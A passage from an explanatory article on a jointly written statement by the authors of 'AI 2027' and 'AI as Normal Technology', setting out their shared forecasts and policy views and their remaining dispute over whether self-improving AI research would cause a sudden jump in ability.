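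They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that existing tests of AI ability would probably soon become too easy. They also thought that in 2029 AI systems might still fail at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight. They thought "strong AGI", their term for systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper, probably wouldn't arrive before then. *AI 2027* agreed only narrowly with this last point, with individual median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

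On policy, both sides wanted AI companies to be open about their safety measures, with independent auditors and protection for whistleblowers. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. As several of FRI's skeptics had noticed, someone can support all of this whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or 25 percent.

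The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where three of the people involved looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. FRI's participants similarly struggled to find events before 2030 that would settle their dispute. Both groups disagreed mainly about what happens later.

The two sides still disagree about whether AI research that improves itself would lead to a sudden jump in ability. *AI 2027* predicts that it would. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think progress would depend on slow feedback from the real world, although they accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the *AI 2027* side, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" and offers the group's entire body of work as its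 best reply, which is too much for a reader to test easily one premise at a time.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the authors together and wrote the first draft of the statement from conversations with them. They then rewrote it until everyone accepted the wording, so each side had to put its view in terms the other could accept, which people publishing separate articles never have to do. When they published the statement, they were also working together on ways to tell earlier which of the two futures is coming. The statement doesn't show that arguing changed anyone's mind, because nobody recorded the authors' views before they began talking, and people willing to write such a statement may have been closer in their views than most opponents.
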